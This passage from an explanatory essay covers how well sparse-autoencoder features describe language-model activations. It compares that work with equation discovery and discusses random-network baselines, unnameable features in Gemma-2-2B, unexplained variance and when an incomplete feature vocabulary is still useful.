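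The trained and random networks did differ in the variety of tokens their features responded to. In the trained networks, this variety was greater in later layers, as one would expect if those features represented more abstract concepts, while most features in the random networks continued to respond to one token or a few. Heap and colleagues therefore recommend comparing every result with a random network. A description can still accurately predict when a feature is active, even if the feature comes from the text and not from anything the network learned.

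Free text can also fail because a feature has no simple description. Zhang and colleagues cite an argument by John Hewitt and colleagues that machines have concepts that people have no words for. On this view, a neuron that seems to respond to unrelated things may be detecting one pattern that people do not recognize.

Zhang and colleagues looked for such mismatches in 36 autoencoders trained on the language model Gemma-2-2B, using the first letters of tokens as the human concepts. For each letter, they took the most specific feature that was active on at least 70% of the tokens beginning with it. Only 5% of these features closely matched their letter. The feature for b also responded to "getBean" and "listBox", so it detected something more like "a b near the start". A simple rule describing this feature scored 0.93 on held-out tokens, but its F1 over the whole vocabulary was only 0.55.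 As with the cubic pendulum, testing on a wider range of inputs revealed an error that the usual test had missed.

Some combinations of features were also hard to name. One feature responded to forms of "add" and another to verbs for sorting, and the tokens that activated both were mainly "add", "insert" and "delete". A person can understand the group from its members, but English has no common word for it.

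This is good evidence that features often differ from the nearest human concept, but weaker evidence about the language model itself, because the mismatch could come from the autoencoders, whose encoders impose their own forms. The experiment also used spelling, where human concepts have exact definitions, and the results may differ for more abstract concepts.

### Where the parallel with equation discovery is weak

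When a regression lacks a term, the other terms can account for part of its effect. Similarly, "dog" can stand in for "pet", and a dozen local features can stand in for a curve. But researchers who study networks have several advantages over those who look for physical laws.

Researchers who look for features in a neural network already know the network's exact equation, and no unmeasured variable can influence the result. If a primitive is missing, they still have a correct description of the network but may lack a readable one. They can also calculate x − x̂, the part of an activation that the features do not explain, for any input.

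Experiments are also much easier to run than in a biology laboratory. A researcher can remove a feature, or change an activation from the value that represents Wednesday to the one that represents Thursday, and check whether the output changes as expected from the label.

An autoencoder learns its directions from the data, which makes it more like AutoSINDy than like SINDy with a fixed library. Only the form of its features is preset, so it can discover a concept that nobody thought to list, provided the concept fits that form.

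A physicist often has good reason to expect a short law, but a trained network may have no short description in any vocabulary. If a set of features fits a network poorly, researchers therefore cannot easily tell whether they chose the wrong form or whether no readable form exists.

### Where the parallel is strong

These advantages help only if researchers use them, and the unexplained part of the activations is easy to ignore even though it is easy to calculate. In Lubana and colleagues' comparison, the standard autoencoders left between 21% and 40% of the variation unexplained. Taking square roots gives a typical error of 46% to 63% of the typical variation, whereas the cubic that replaced the pendulum's sine had a typical error of 0.06%. The remainder may be unimportant, or it may contain whole concepts that do not fit the encoder's form. Running the network on x̂ instead of x shows how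 much the remainder matters for the network's predictions, but not what it represents.

As in equation discovery, researchers can also mistake a good score for proof of the right form. Lubana and colleagues' method and the best standard autoencoder had the same reconstruction error on web text but represented the activations differently, so researchers could not tell from the error which form was right. A stricter test is to use the features to control the network. Bhalla and colleagues explain that changing one feature often works poorly because it pushes the activation off its curve, into a region the network does not normally use. A local approximation fails there much as the cubic pendulum equation fails beyond its training range.

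### When a partial vocabulary is enough

An incomplete set of features can still be useful. Bhalla and colleagues write that autoencoders' mismatch with curved concepts is not by itself a reason to reject them. They cite the use of autoencoders to debug deployed networks and to find candidate biomarkers in a model trained on epigenetic data (data on the chemical marks that regulate genes). Song and colleagues describe a similar view, in which features are a practical way to divide up a network's activity rather than a complete inventory of it.

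Whether a vocabulary is sufficient depends on the question. Yan and colleagues describe a hypothetical network that diagnoses pneumonia from chest X-rays. One of its neurons appears to detect cloudy areas of the lung but responds to markings that identify the hospital. To find out whether the network relies on these markings, a researcher needs a vocabulary that includes them and an experiment that adds or removes them. Other concepts missing from the vocabulary would not affect the answer.

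The same list could not rule out other improper shortcuts. If the network also relied on, say, the type of X-ray machine, and neither the list nor the features included it, the explanation would look just as complete.
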